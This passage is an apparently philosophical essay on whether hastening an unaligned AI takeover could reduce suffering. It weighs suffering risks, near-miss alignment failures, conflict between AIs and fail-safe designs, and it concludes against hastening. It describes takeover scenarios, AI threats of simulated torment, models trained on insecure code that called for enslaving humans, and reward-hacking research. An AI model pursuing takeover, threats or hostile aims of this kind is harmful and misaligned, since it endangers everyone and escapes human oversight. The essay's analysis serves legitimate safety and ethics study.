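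These workers might feel bad much more often than they felt good. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's hypothesis that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as running from danger, while positive ones encourage open-ended activities like play, which build skills and friendships. An AI could have a use for the specific responses but not for workers who develop on their own. The workers might also suffer without physical pain. Tomasik suggests that a robot whose pain had been switched off for battle could still find losing its head extremely distressing, because it would have failed at its task.

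An unaligned AI might also have few sentient workers. Tomasik quotes a 2016 argument by Schneider that human consciousness is associated with new tasks that need attention. A superintelligence that had mastered everything might operate without it, much as an experienced driver on a familiar road hardly thinks about driving. Tomasik has some sympathy with this argument. Once a paperclip factory was running, simple machines could repeat the same steps indefinitely, without hunger, predators or fights. But he thinks the AI would still need a few intelligent supervisors, and would probably devote at least a few planets' worth of computing power to research and planning. If such computers can suffer at all, there could still be a great deal of suffering.

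The main uncertainty is whether AI systems can suffer. If simple learning algorithms can suffer, almost any large AI system could contain sufferers by accident. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has suggested, suffering may be much less common. It may also be possible to design minds motivated only by degrees of happiness, an idea that Sotala and Gloor take from the philosopher David Pearce. An AI indifferent to suffering would have no reason to choose this design unless it worked at least as well as the alternatives.

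The AI might also create minds to study them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described an AI that simulates humans in enough detail to make them conscious, puts them in different situations to learn about psychology and society, and then deletes them. He calls the mistreatment of simulated minds "mind crime". Sotala and Gloor add that an AI might simulate the evolution of life to estimate how likely it is to meet aliens, and so repeat the suffering of wild animals many times over. An AI that expected a war could simulate the battles beforehand. Tomasik thinks these simulations would matter far more morally than today's war games if the simulated soldiers were detailed enough.

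It is unclear how much detail an AI's simulations would need. Tomasik cites Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility, according to which the only way to find out what some systems will do is to run them step by step. If brains and ecosystems are like this, rough models of them won't be enough. But an exact simulation of a planet seems to need a computer at least as big as the planet, so the AI would have to leave out most of the detail. Ecologists already get reasonable results from very crude simulations of ecosystems, and presumably nothing in those simulations feels anything. The prediction that an AI's simulations would contain suffering therefore rests on two guesses, that simulated creatures can feel and that the AI would have questions it could answer only by simulating them closely.

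### Threats between AIs, and expansion into space

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* calls the risk of suffering as a by-product an incidental s-risk, and the risk of intentional harm by intelligent beings with great resources an agential s-risk. For example, if one AI wanted territory from a rival that cared about suffering, it could create enormous numbers of minds in agony, or threaten to, until the rival gave in. Sotala and Gloor warn that even a well-meant AI whose goal was to reduce suffering could attract such threats.

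Victims of this kind could be far worse off than sentient workers, because the AI would design them to suffer as much as possible. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that minds built purely for experience might produce orders of magnitude more experience per unit of energy than minds built for work. They point out that a human body spends only about a fifth of its energy on the brain, and only a small part of that on intense experience.

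The scenario requires at least two powerful agents, one of which cares about suffering, and a threat that works better than a deal. A single AI without rivals has nobody to threaten. Tomasik expects either one AI or a stable alliance to be in charge in the long run, though aliens might later become rivals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect conflicts like this to use few resources because everyone loses from them. The scenario is the most speculative source of suffering discussed here, but also the one where a tiny share of an AI's resources could do the most harm. The broader fear that expansion into space leads to conflict is also disputed. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the philosopher Phil Torres, rejects his picture of hostile civilisations in space but agrees that s-risks belong in any strategic discussion of humanity's future there.

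Expansion could multiply all the other kinds of suffering, though it would add no new kind. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. If an AI captured all the Sun's light and caused just a millionth as much suffering per unit of light as there is on Earth now, it would still cause about 2,000 times Earth's present suffering, using a single star. Tomasik accepts that an expanding AI might also reduce suffering by killing any wild animals on other planets. But he thinks planet-bound life uses so little of its star's energy that running computers on the rest would probably add more suffering than those deaths prevented.

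Nobody has built a machine that could settle another solar system, so all of this is a forecast. But an AI that would take the Earth apart for its matter and energy would have the same reason to go to other stars. A negative utilitarian who relies on that reasoning to predict the end of humanity can't also assume that the AI would stay in our solar system.

### Tomasik's comparison with a human future

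Even if an AI takeover didn't end suffering, it might lead to less suffering than humans would cause. Tomasik makes the most detailed comparison, between a typical rogue AI and what he calls a human-inspired AI. He assigns each source of suffering a number in arbitrary units, and describes these numbers as made up. In the table, higher numbers mean more suffering and negative numbers mean suffering prevented.

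| Source of suffering | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines | 20 | 30 |
| Laboratory experiments and scientific simulations | 80 | 60 |
| Extreme behaviour that humans would think crazy | 10 | – |
| Wild animals, kept alive or simulated for nature's sake | – | 3.2 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | – | 100 |
| Sadists with computing power | – | 15 |
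| Unforeseen ways to make the physical universe larger or longer-lasting | 100 | 70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | – | −50 |
| Total | 210 | 228.2 |

Humans would cause less suffering through experiments than an unaligned AI because they have more empathy. But Tomasik thinks human values would take more computing to satisfy. A paperclip needs no computing once it has been made, whereas people might want to keep rich simulated worlds running forever. Most of those worlds could be pleasant and still contain video-game monsters that really suffer, or insects eaten by spiders on the ceiling at a party. People are also more likely than most AIs to be sadistic or kind.

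The totals slightly favour the rogue AI, but small changes reverse them. If the simulations that people value caused 50 units instead of 100, the human total would fall to 178.2. Tomasik notes that the rogue AI's largest entry, for speculative physics, might turn into a benefit of about 50 if the AI's goal was to minimise something, such as cancer, since a smaller universe might serve that goal. The rogue AI's total would then be 60. He guesses that minimisers are less common than maximisers but doesn't know by how much. He assigns no number in either column to near misses, in which an AI gets human values almost right.

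Tomasik says that his analysis has "huge error bars" and that considerations he hasn't thought of might dominate everything else. He leaves open whether a rogue AI would cause more suffering than the alternatives. He also wrote the essay when he thought AI might be a long way off. In 2014 he gave a probability of about 75% that humans would build human-level AI within roughly 300 years, assuming no major disaster. His figures are most useful as a list of things to compare. They can't support the hastening argument, because a difference of 18 invented units is no basis for deciding the fate of everyone alive. But they also give critics reason not to assume that a rogue AI must cause more suffering than people would.

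### What a surviving human civilisation might do

Tomasik is pessimistic about humans too. In the 2011 essay, last updated in July 2019, he estimates a chance of about 70% that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduced. This estimate counts only suffering and excludes any compromise that people who care about suffering might reach with those who want to expand. It also compares human expansion with no expansion, so it isn't an estimate of whether humans would cause more suffering than an AI.

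He reasons that people might make other planets habitable and fill them with animals, send microbes to planets where life could evolve, or simulate nature because they find it beautiful. Sotala and Gloor imagine online games full of sentient characters, and point out that a player today may kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents in one game. They also imagine an AI that gives every person a planet or galaxy to run without rules, which some people would use for cruelty. Competition could cause suffering even without cruelty. Bostrom has pointed out that if copied human minds did most of the work, and anxious minds were more productive, employers would have a reason to create anxious ones, though the economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to be mostly happy. Progress has brought new suffering before, as with the estimated 68 billion animals people slaughtered for food in 2012.

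However, humans are the only beings known to try to reduce the suffering of strangers and other species. People already vaccinate some wild animals against rabies. Factory farming exists because it is a cheap way to produce meat, and cheaper meat grown from cells could end much of it even if people became no kinder. Sotala and Gloor think that an aligned superintelligence could prevent almost all of the suffering they describe, including suffering from competition or cruelty. Pearce has proposed "cosmic rescue missions" to help suffering animals on other planets. Tomasik likes the idea but points out that nobody has found any such animals, that environmentalists might object, and that spreading life is easier than helping it. He still puts the probability that technological development would prevent more suffering than it caused at about 30%.

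Even an AI that killed everything on Earth and then stopped might not end suffering in this region of space for good, because aliens might colonise it later. Tomasik works through an example in which human-led expansion into space causes half a unit of suffering and expansion by an average alien civilisation causes one. He allows a 50% chance that humans lose control to a rogue AI or to competitive pressures, in which case expansion from Earth also causes one unit. Expansion from Earth then causes 0.75 units on average, so it is better than no expansion only if the chance that aliens would otherwise take the same region is above 75%. He finds a chance that high hard to believe, so the example is another reason for pessimism about human expansion.

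### The dispute over preventing extinction

Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that efforts to prevent human extinction improve the long-term future on most moral views that judge acts by their consequences. Their main argument is that powerful future people or AIs may share many of our values or care about things we find pointless, but very few will want exactly what we would hate. An AI that only wants to make paperclips, for example, has nothing against flourishing lives. So if future agents deliberately create huge numbers of happy or miserable minds, the happy ones should greatly outnumber the miserable ones.

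This argument is weaker for people who care mainly about suffering. Happy minds count for little in their view, and they still have to worry about side effects, such as sentient tools whose owners don't think about their welfare. Brauner and Grosse-Holz admit that colonising space looks bad on a view strongly focused on preventing harm, at least if the universe is otherwise empty. They think a surviving humanity's option to study the question and decide against expansion is worth little, because the civilisations wise enough to hold back are mostly ones that would have expanded fairly humanely anyway. In one of their models, the value of the future probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9, and having this option adds just 0.07.

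Brauner and Grosse-Holz then consider what would happen in humanity's absence. They imagine Ana, who expects human expansion to do more harm than good. If she thinks whoever might expand instead would do even worse, she has a reason to want humans to survive. Finally, they construct the moral view least favourable to their conclusion. Someone with this view cares mainly about preventing harm, is unlikely to change their mind and shares few of other people's values. To this person, efforts to prevent extinction in general look roughly neutral, but preventing extinction by misaligned AI still looks probably good, because the AI would also colonise space and probably wouldn't care about the minds it created.

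That conclusion bears directly on premise 3, and it comes from an argument tailored to people who might welcome extinction. But it relies on the judgement that an AI with arbitrary goals would treat sentient beings worse than humans would. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mostly cite earlier discussions to support this judgement, and given Tomasik's figures, a person focused on suffering could doubt it.

Their article drew two long responses. In *A longtermist critique of "The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive"*, Anthony DiGiovanni disputes its moral premises and its predictions about future civilisations. He thinks the value of preventing extinction isn't robustly positive, and that reducing s-risks or otherwise changing humanity's course is more promising. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues wrote the other, *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction*, for an exercise in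 which they agreed to argue against the article before doing much research. They suggest that, on some suffering-focused views, an unconscious AI that ended all suffering on Earth might be better than humans who spread suffering through the galaxy. But they think the most severe case for welcoming extinction is that it could prevent humans from building a misaligned AI that ran simulations full of suffering.

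One member of the team agrees with Brauner and Grosse-Holz that human survival is good on balance, because people are much more likely to build an AI that maximises good things than one that maximises bad things. A strict negative utilitarian can't use this reason, since it counts happiness. Still, both responses mainly give reasons to doubt that human survival is good, and a bleak human future wouldn't show that an AI would leave a future with no one left to suffer.

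### How likely an empty world has to be

A simple calculation shows how much confidence the argument needs. Let the suffering expected under human control be 1, and the suffering expected after a takeover that leaves or creates sentient minds be 5. If a takeover ends all sentience with probability q, its expected suffering is

q × 0 + (1 − q) × 5 = 5(1 − q)

Expected suffering is lower under a takeover than under human control only if q, the probability that a takeover ends all suffering, is above 0.8. If q is 0.7, for example, a takeover would probably end all suffering, but expected suffering would still be 1.5 units, compared with 1 under human control.

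An 80% chance of an empty world requires several things to happen. Suppose that a takeover has a 90% chance of killing all humans, that in those cases it has a 90% chance of killing all other animals too, and that an AI which has done both has a 90% chance of never creating a mind that suffers. The chance of an empty world is then about 73%. To reach 80%, each step would need a probability of about 93%.

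The numbers 1 and 5 are invented, and the threshold depends heavily on them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also use made-up figures in one example, where a future run by indifferent agents scores −100 and one run by good agents scores −10 under a view focused on preventing harm. At that ten-to-one ratio, a takeover would need more than a 90% chance of ending all sentience. Tomasik's totals give a ratio of about 0.92 to one, so on his figures a takeover would be slightly better even with no chance of ending sentience. If human control held 0.5 units instead of 1, the threshold would rise from 0.8 to 0.9. If humans relieved more suffering elsewhere than they caused, human control would score below zero and would be better than even a takeover certain to end sentience on Earth.

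As in the earlier example for premise 4, a rare disaster can account for most of the average. The figure of 5 could come from a hundred possible takeovers, 99 that each lead to one unit of suffering and one that leads to 401. If the worst case held 4,001 units instead, the average would be 41 and the threshold would rise to nearly 0.98.

Nobody can estimate these inputs well, because nobody knows which machines could suffer, whether an AI would find such machines useful, how bad the worst conflicts could get, or whether a surviving humanity would become kinder as it became more powerful. Sotala and Gloor recommend research into the biological and computational basis of suffering, which might eventually help identify which machines could suffer. It would help much less in estimating how bad the worst conflicts could get, because that depends on the choices of agents that don't yet exist.

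## Whether hastening a takeover would reduce suffering

Premise 4, that hastening a takeover would lower expected suffering, could be false even if an unaligned AI takeover would lead to less suffering than continued human control. Hastening a takeover would also change the likelihood of other outcomes. If an AI's makers have less time to get its goals right, the chance that they get them almost right changes too. An AI with almost the right goals would keep people or other minds in existence, and could make them suffer far more than an AI indifferent to them would.

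### Arriving sooner and being less aligned

Hastening a takeover could change when a powerful AI arrives or what goals it has. Suppose only the date changed, and a takeover that ends all suffering came a year early. It would prevent a year of the suffering now on Earth, which is a huge amount by ordinary standards. But on the assumptions used earlier for expansion into space, an AI that captured all the Sun's light could cause about 2,000 times Earth's present suffering. Over a million years, that would equal two billion years of suffering at Earth's present level. Hastening the takeover by a year would therefore do more harm than good if it raised the chance of this outcome by more than one in two billion.

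If the rush lowered that chance by more than one in two billion, that would also matter more than the year. So a negative utilitarian should care about the date mainly because it affects what kind of AI people build. An AI that came early would probably be less aligned, because alignment research takes time. The size of the difference depends on whether that research speeds up along with everything else. Some of it would, since researchers need capable systems to experiment on.

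### Near misses

A near miss happens when people try to give an AI human values and nearly succeed. On his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik gives two simplified examples. In SignFlip, an AI has a perfect measure of everything humanity values and is told to maximize it, but a cosmic ray flips a plus to a minus in its memory. The AI then minimizes the measure and fills every galaxy it can reach with torment, using the same knowledge that would have let it build a paradise. In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to create as many happy beings as it can, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly off, and it fills the universe with minds that suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. The suffering would be much less dense than in SignFlip, because the AI isn't trying to cause it.

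Tomasik hopes SignFlip is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory can deal with cosmic rays, and independent teams could check each other's work for a misplaced minus sign. But he points out that almost-right instructions have done harm before. In 2016, John Podesta, the chair of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received a fraudulent email asking for his password. A campaign aide, Charles Delavan, told a colleague that the email was "legitimate", and later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". A reply of gibberish would have done no harm, but after this one the attackers got into the account.

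An AI could also copy human values too faithfully. Sotala and Gloor discuss AIs that learn what to value from human behaviour and history, and give the example of Victorian London, where some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "lascivious" dreams. An AI that gave such values too much weight could cause a great deal of suffering. Sotala and Gloor think an AI built on a slightly altered recipe for utopia might cause far more suffering than one with goals completely unlike ours.

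In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) turned this worry into a design principle. He uses "hyperexistential risk" for any AI whose outcome is worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He argues that a safe design should be so different from any such AI that no simple fault could turn it into one. An AI that contains V, a representation of human values, could become one through a single flipped sign. V would also identify the outcome its makers would hate most, so a blackmailer would know what to threaten the AI with.

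One could try to protect such an AI with a decoy, a even stronger aversion to something harmless, such as a sheet of paper with a particular string of characters on it. If the AI's sign flipped, it would then cover the universe in that paper. Yudkowsky explains that this wouldn't work, because the AI would realise that nobody would make such paper if it didn't have the aversion, and would leave the aversion out of any successor it built. He considers using a decoy that would occur anyway, but prefers to keep the dangerous knowledge out of early systems. These systems would carry out limited tasks, avoid side effects their operators hadn't approved, and treat death and fates worse than death as equally bad without learning to tell them apart. If the sign flipped in one of them, the result would be no worse than a universe full of paperclips.

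Yudkowsky thinks few possible AIs would inflict fates worse than death, because most simple goals would lead an AI merely to kill us. This suggests that the worst near misses are unlikely. He also thinks the rarity of such AIs lets designers stay well away from them, whereas any AI powerful enough to save the world is unavoidably close to one that could destroy it.

### A calculation with three outcomes

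To see how much near misses matter to premise 4, set suffering at 1 if humans stay in control, 0.4 if an AI with goals unrelated to human values takes over, and 100 in a near miss. These numbers are invented, and 0.4 is generous to the hastening argument. Now suppose that hastening moves 2 percentage points of probability from human control to a takeover, and half a point from human control to a near miss. The change in expected suffering is

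0.02 × (0.4 − 1) + 0.005 × (100 − 1) = −0.012 + 0.495 = +0.483

Expected suffering rises by about 0.48, even though hastening adds four times as much probability to the takeover as to the near miss. It would rise by 0.475 even if the takeover permanently ended all suffering. So even if Premise 3 were completely true of takeovers by indifferent AIs, it would make almost no difference to the result. Hastening would reduce expected suffering only if it moved less than about 0.012 percentage points of probability to near misses, or less than one point for every 165 it moved to takeovers.

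The figure of 100 is the obvious one to question. Tomasik suggests, purely for illustration, that our future might by default contain a millionth of the suffering that someone could create in it. SignFlip would then be a million times as bad as the default. If one near miss in 10,000 were like SignFlip and the rest contained no suffering, the average would still be 100. But Tomasik doesn't claim that near misses are worse overall than other outcomes. An AI with slightly wrong values might misunderstand what a sentient being is, and so create very few of them. It might also still know to avoid the worst agony, whereas a paperclipper would have no objection to simulating animals being eaten alive by predators. If an average near miss were only 3.4 times as bad as human control, the calculation above would come out at zero, and with any lower figure it would favour hastening.

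### Whether less alignment work would mean fewer near misses

Rather than dispute the figure of 100, a defender of premise 4 would do better to challenge the calculation's assumption that hastening makes near misses more common. A near miss requires people to have aimed at human values. If an AI's makers did hardly any alignment work, they might get a paperclipper, and near misses would become rarer.

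Tomasik takes this possibility seriously and compares it to the Laffer curve, on which a government collects no tax at a rate of 0% and, in theory, none at 100%, since nobody would bother to earn anything. The risk of a near miss is likewise close to zero with no alignment research, zero with perfect alignment research, and highest somewhere in between. Whether a little more research raises or lowers the risk depends on which side of the peak we are on.

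A simple model shows that losing alignment work can make near misses either more or less likely, depending on how likely alignment was to succeed. Suppose an AI's makers have a chance a of pointing it at human values at all and, if they manage that, the same chance a of getting the details right. The chance of a near miss, where they manage the first but not the second, is a(1 − a). If a falls from 0.9 to 0.8, that chance rises from 9% to 16%. If a falls from 0.2 to 0.1, it drops from 16% to 9%.

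The table includes both possibilities in the earlier calculation. Without hastening, the assumed chance is 60% that humans stay in control and 2% that there is a near miss. In the last column, hastening raises the chance of a takeover by 2.5 percentage points, with 2 points coming from human control and half a point from near misses.

| Outcome | Suffering | No hastening | Hastening makes near misses more common | Hastening makes near misses rarer |
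|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | 1 | 60% | 57.5% | 58% |
| Takeover by an indifferent AI | 0.4 | 38% | 40% | 40.5% |
| Near miss | 100 | 2% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Expected suffering | | 2.752 | 3.235 | 2.242 |

If near misses become rarer, expected suffering falls by 0.51, so the sign of the whole calculation depends on the side of the peak.

There is some reason to think that doing less alignment work wouldn't produce paperclippers. Language models learn from human writing, so they pick up what people love and hate whether or not anyone tries to align them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page describes several experiments on what can then go wrong. In one, published in *Nature* in 2026, Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained models on the narrow task of writing insecure code. Some of the models then claimed that AI should enslave humans, or gave malicious advice on matters unrelated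 to code, in as many as half of the test cases. In an earlier version of the work, the effect disappeared if the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Woodruff (2025) found a milder effect after training GPT-4.1 only on unpopular tastes in things like music and architecture, with about 16% of its answers misaligned.

These models weren't indifferent to people, as a paperclipper is. Careless training made them hostile, which is closer to a flipped sign. A chatbot that gives a hostile answer is very different from a superintelligence that wants to hurt people, and nobody knows whether future systems will resemble today's. But the zero on the left of Tomasik's curve represents an AI that nobody has pointed towards human values at all, and companies that sell assistants to the public are unlikely to build one. If the least aligned AI they would plausibly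 build already knows a lot about human values, cutting alignment work might leave the risk of near misses roughly unchanged, or raise it.

Since most people don't want astronomical suffering, Sotala and Gloor expect general alignment work to lower the risk of it. This seems more likely than not, but their argument assumes that alignment succeeds, and the dispute is over what happens when it narrowly fails.

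### Acting without knowing the sign

If someone considers the two hastening columns in the table equally likely, hastening lowers expected suffering very slightly, by 0.0135. If they put the chance that near misses become more common at 52% instead of 50%, hastening raises expected suffering by about 0.006. Nobody can tell 50% from 52% on a question like this. Someone might only be able to say that the chance is between 40% and 60%, which gives anything from a fall of 0.11 to a rise of 0.09.

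People who are unsure whether a takeover would do good or harm cannot test one on a small scale first, or stop it once it has happened. A takeover by definition gives AI systems lasting control, and if it has killed everyone, nobody is left to notice the mistake. Holding back also carries risk, because companies continue to build AI in the meantime and a near miss may be just as permanent. But people who hold back can still learn more about what causes near misses and act on it.

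The favourable column also supports a strong argument against hastening. Nearly all of the benefit of hastening in that column comes from making a near miss half a percentage point less likely. If researchers shifted that half point from near misses to human control, without making a takeover more likely, expected suffering would fall by 0.495. That is 97% of the reduction that hastening achieves in its best case, and it doesn't require anyone to die. A negative utilitarian who believes that near misses are the main danger should therefore work on preventing them.

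One could also respond to this much uncertainty by leaving the far future out of the decision. In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), Kollin, Clifton and colleagues develop ways to set aside consequences about which one is clueless and decide based on the rest. They say this favours helping people in the near term. A strict negative utilitarian who did this would still see some appeal in a takeover that ended present suffering, but could help people in pain and farmed animals today by ordinary means, with a far better idea of the result.

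### Fail-safe AI and other work on s-risks

*Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016) proposed that people who care mainly about suffering should work on how AI fails. Reaching utopia requires the right group to build the AI, settle on good values, describe them correctly and avoid many technical mistakes. Avoiding the worst outcomes should be easier. Gloor calls measures "fail-safe" if they reduce the suffering an AI causes once control has failed.

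Gloor suggests working first on the problems that lead to the worst near misses, so that later progress on alignment is less likely to end in disaster. Researchers could compare ways of giving an AI its values by how bad the result would be if each went wrong. They could also give the AI a simpler, less ambitious backup goal, to be used if the main goal fails certain safety checks. The hard parts are choosing checks that people with different values accept and making sure the backup starts when it should. Sotala and Gloor add that the backup goal shouldn't be to reduce suffering, since that would invite threats from rival AIs.

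Other proposals are for projects that take few precautions. Gloor suggests giving early experiments a "dummy goal" that would be easy to program and useful for measuring progress, but fairly harmless if the system unexpectedly became superintelligent. He also recommends safety work on whichever kinds of AI would fail worst. A paperclip maximiser would have few resources to spare for simulations that might contain suffering, while an AI whose only goal is to protect one paperclip, or its own reward signal, could devote almost all its resources to research and defence. He therefore thought that systems trained purely by rewards might need the most attention.

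Gloor added that anyone pursuing these proposals should avoid speeding up AI development, either in general or in approaches that are hard to control. He also thought his own organisation had spent too long on whether AI safety as a whole is good or bad for reducing suffering. AI safety includes many kinds of work, and a person can choose the kinds that help. This largely answers the worry about Tomasik's curve, because people can work to lower its peak instead of moving along it.

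Some recent research does roughly this. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Gloor's paper, now studies how language models come to behave like malicious characters. In its *Model Persona Research Agenda*, the Center says its main concern is the deliberate creation of suffering, and it now considers motives other than conflict that might lead an AI to do this. The traits it studies include spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness. The Center helped develop inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait. Because the instruction already accounts for the bad behaviour, training changes the model's general character less, and the model shows much less of the trait once the instruction is gone. In *A Case for Model Persona Research* (2025), the Center says that preventing malicious characters probably reduces both s-risks and the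 risk of human extinction.

Its other main subject is conflict between AIs. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, but can't immediately check what the other has done. Both may make the demand and end up in a fight that neither wanted. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how they bargain that leaves both better off, whatever their original strategies were. For example, an AI that cares about suffering could build a successor that cares slightly more about preventing something harmless, such as the destruction of a certain pile of stones. A rival that wanted to threaten the successor would then threaten the stones. The successor would concede no more than before, and nobody would suffer if the threat were carried out.

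DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably find such arrangements on their own, but that hasty early decisions could rule them out. As a precaution, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, no one could approve the harmless substitute goal. An AI might also demand more because it expected conflict to do little harm, and its rivals might then refuse the arrangement. Hastening a takeover would leave less time to solve such problems, so it could raise the risk of terrible conflicts as well as of near misses.

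Even people who work full time on reducing s-risks worry about doing harm by accident. In *2025 Plans*, the Center on Long-Term Risk set out to study when and how interventions reliably reduce s-risks. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) warns that many intuitive approaches can have unintended consequences, and says its researchers are checking whether their own work on malicious characters and bargaining could make things worse. Hastening a takeover should require at least as much care, since the measures they are checking are mild and an AI company could drop them if they didn't work.

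Other suffering-focused writers want changes in policy. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* proposes checking whether existing ideas, such as better monitoring of AI systems, limits on their use and international cooperation, also work well for reducing suffering, and adjusting those that don't. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* adds that an AI aligned with society's present values could lock in its moral failings. Someone who accepts this has a reason to want AI with better values, including more concern for animals and artificial minds, but no reason to prefer an AI with no concern for anyone.

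### How much one group could change the date

A small group that decided to hasten AI would add to an already enormous effort. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus* (July 2026), AI investment this year is on track to exceed the GDP of a top 30 national economy, and revenues from the most advanced models have grown by over 400% in a year. An economy of that rank produces at least $400 billion a year.

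For comparison, the Center on Long-Term Risk hoped to raise $400,000 to complete its 2026 budget. The money would go to research into s-risks, so the sum is only a guide to what a small group can raise. It is a millionth of $400 billion. If progress were proportional to spending, a group that spent $400,000 on speeding up AI would bring it forward by a millionth of a year, or about 32 seconds. If its money were a thousand times as effective as everyone else's, it would bring AI forward by about nine hours. Even this may be too high, because companies would probably have already paid for any really promising work.

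The estimate applies to ordinary small groups but not to everyone who might hold the view, because people can have influence without spending money. A single discovery can save a field years, and a person with authority inside a large company may affect its plans far more than any outside donor.

A small group can have more effect on how AI behaves than on when it arrives, because far fewer people work on alignment than on AI as a whole. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that OpenAI, Anthropic and many others followed up on research about insecure code that it had contributed to. It also says Anthropic found that inoculation prompting effectively prevents a model from cheating on its training tasks and the wider misalignment that such cheating can cause. This is the Center's own account of its influence, but it describes what a few researchers achieved within a couple of years.

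## Reasons to cooperate with people who want humanity to survive

A small research group can change how AI behaves only if developers adopt its ideas, and it might also need support from donors, voters and officials. Nearly all of these people want humanity to survive. A negative utilitarian who tried to hasten a takeover would be attacking the people whose help they depend on. According to premise 5, no consideration, including this one, outweighs the benefits of hastening. To test that premise, suppose that premises 1 to 4 are true, and that hastening would lower expected suffering a little if nobody reacted to it.

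### Backlash and retaliation

If someone tried to bring about an AI takeover to reduce suffering, people would probably come to distrust everyone who shares that aim, including the many who would never kill anyone. Donors would leave, AI companies would refuse to talk to them, and they would have to stop work that might have prevented far more suffering than the takeover attempt. Vinding's *Why altruists should be cooperative* (2020) makes a milder version of this argument. People care how their associations make them look, so they are drawn to a friendly movement and may come to oppose a hostile one. Most people would also give at least weak support to preventing intense suffering if it required almost no sacrifice, and Vinding thinks a hostile movement loses this support.

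*On Matti Häyry's Exit Duty Generator* suggests that people could suffer from knowing that others seriously advocate negative utilitarianism, which might be a reason for negative utilitarians to stop advocating it. This distress is presumably small compared with the suffering a movement could prevent, but an attempt to end humanity would frighten people far more than a philosophy paper does.

Almost anyone who tried to hasten a takeover would fail, so they would have reason to fear a backlash, even though a successful attempt would leave nobody to feel betrayed. Sabotage that raised the chance of a takeover by 0.1 percentage points would make no difference to the outcome 999 times out of 1,000, and in many of those cases people would survive to find out who did it.

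People who want humanity to survive might also take revenge. Vinding sees some reason to think that the most worrying s-risks involve deliberate harm, and that most of these would arise from conflict or animosity. He lists polarisation, hatred and retribution among the likely risk factors. He warns that if altruists are needlessly antagonistic, others may attack the things altruists care about. People who hate suffering are especially vulnerable to this, because an enemy can hurt them by making someone else suffer, and few other people care enough about the victims to protect them.

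Sabotage by one group today would more likely lead to arrests and closer surveillance than to cruelty by whoever controls powerful AI later. But someone who believes that the worst outcomes contain a hundred times the suffering of an ordinary future can't ignore even a very small increase in their probability.

### Moral trade

In a moral trade, people with different values make an agreement that each side judges better than acting alone. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines a struggle between deep ecologists, who want to preserve ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who would remove most wild habitats to end the suffering in them. Each side has a 50% chance of winning control of the future. If victory is worth 100 and defeat is worth nothing, fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. But the ecologists care more about large animals and the variety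 of species than about the number of insects. The welfarists could therefore remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and still leave the ecologists with a world about 60% as good as victory, so both sides would get 60 for certain.

Negative utilitarians and people who want humanity to survive also care most about different things. In the invented figures used earlier, suffering is 1 if humans stay in control, 0.4 after a takeover by an indifferent AI, and 100 in the worst outcomes. On those figures, a negative utilitarian should be willing to make a takeover one percentage point less likely in return for a reduction of 0.01 percentage points in the chance of the worst outcomes.

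Reducing s-risks should be fairly easy to achieve, because hardly anyone wants the worst outcomes. The Center for Reducing Suffering thinks people who disagree about which future to aim for can still agree to stay well away from the worst ones. Drawing on work by Althaus and Gloor, it compares preventing extinction to buying more tickets in a lottery where some tickets are s-risks. Reducing s-risks makes the average ticket better, which appeals to people whether or not they want more tickets.

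The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014) suggests one such bargain. People who care mainly about suffering would accept others' ambition to settle space. In exchange, the settlers would work harder to reduce the suffering this caused, and would put more effort into making settlement humane and well governed than into making it likely. Tomasik has serious reservations about space settlement but is willing to let others pursue it, and hopes they will consider safeguards in return.

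Suffering-focused groups can offer research, money and political support, which are useful to others whether or not anyone has considered sabotage. A promise not to sabotage AI would be a poor offer, because asking for concessions in return for leaving humanity alone is a threat, and giving in to threats invites more of them.

Moral trades often fail. Tomasik suggests that the two sides may disagree about who would win a fight, or overestimate their own strength. He also says that any bargain will reflect power more than fairness, with each side getting a share roughly in line with its chance of winning. Strict negative utilitarians are few and have little power, so they can't expect much, though they may not need much if what they want takes few resources. Some people would also refuse any compromise. For example, someone who thought a brain's value grew with the square of its size would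 prefer a 50% chance of getting all the matter in the universe to a guarantee of half of it. Someone who valued only a completely empty universe might refuse for a similar reason, but a negative utilitarian should welcome any reduction in suffering. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, people who think ethics is only about reducing bad things have no reason in principle to seek an empty world, and strong practical reasons to compromise.

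Each side may also be tempted to cheat. The Center on Long-Term Risk illustrates this with two clubs that promote rival text editors at the same fair. An hour spent organising the fair brings each club 10 new members, while an hour spent on a club's own booth brings that club 15 and the rival none. Each club counts a new member for its rival as half as bad as a new member of its own is good. If both spend the hour organising, each scores 10, and if both work on their booths, each scores 7.5. If one works on its booth while the other organises, the first scores 20 and the second scores −2.5. A club therefore scores 10 more by working on its booth, whatever its rival does, even though both clubs score higher when both organise than when neither does.

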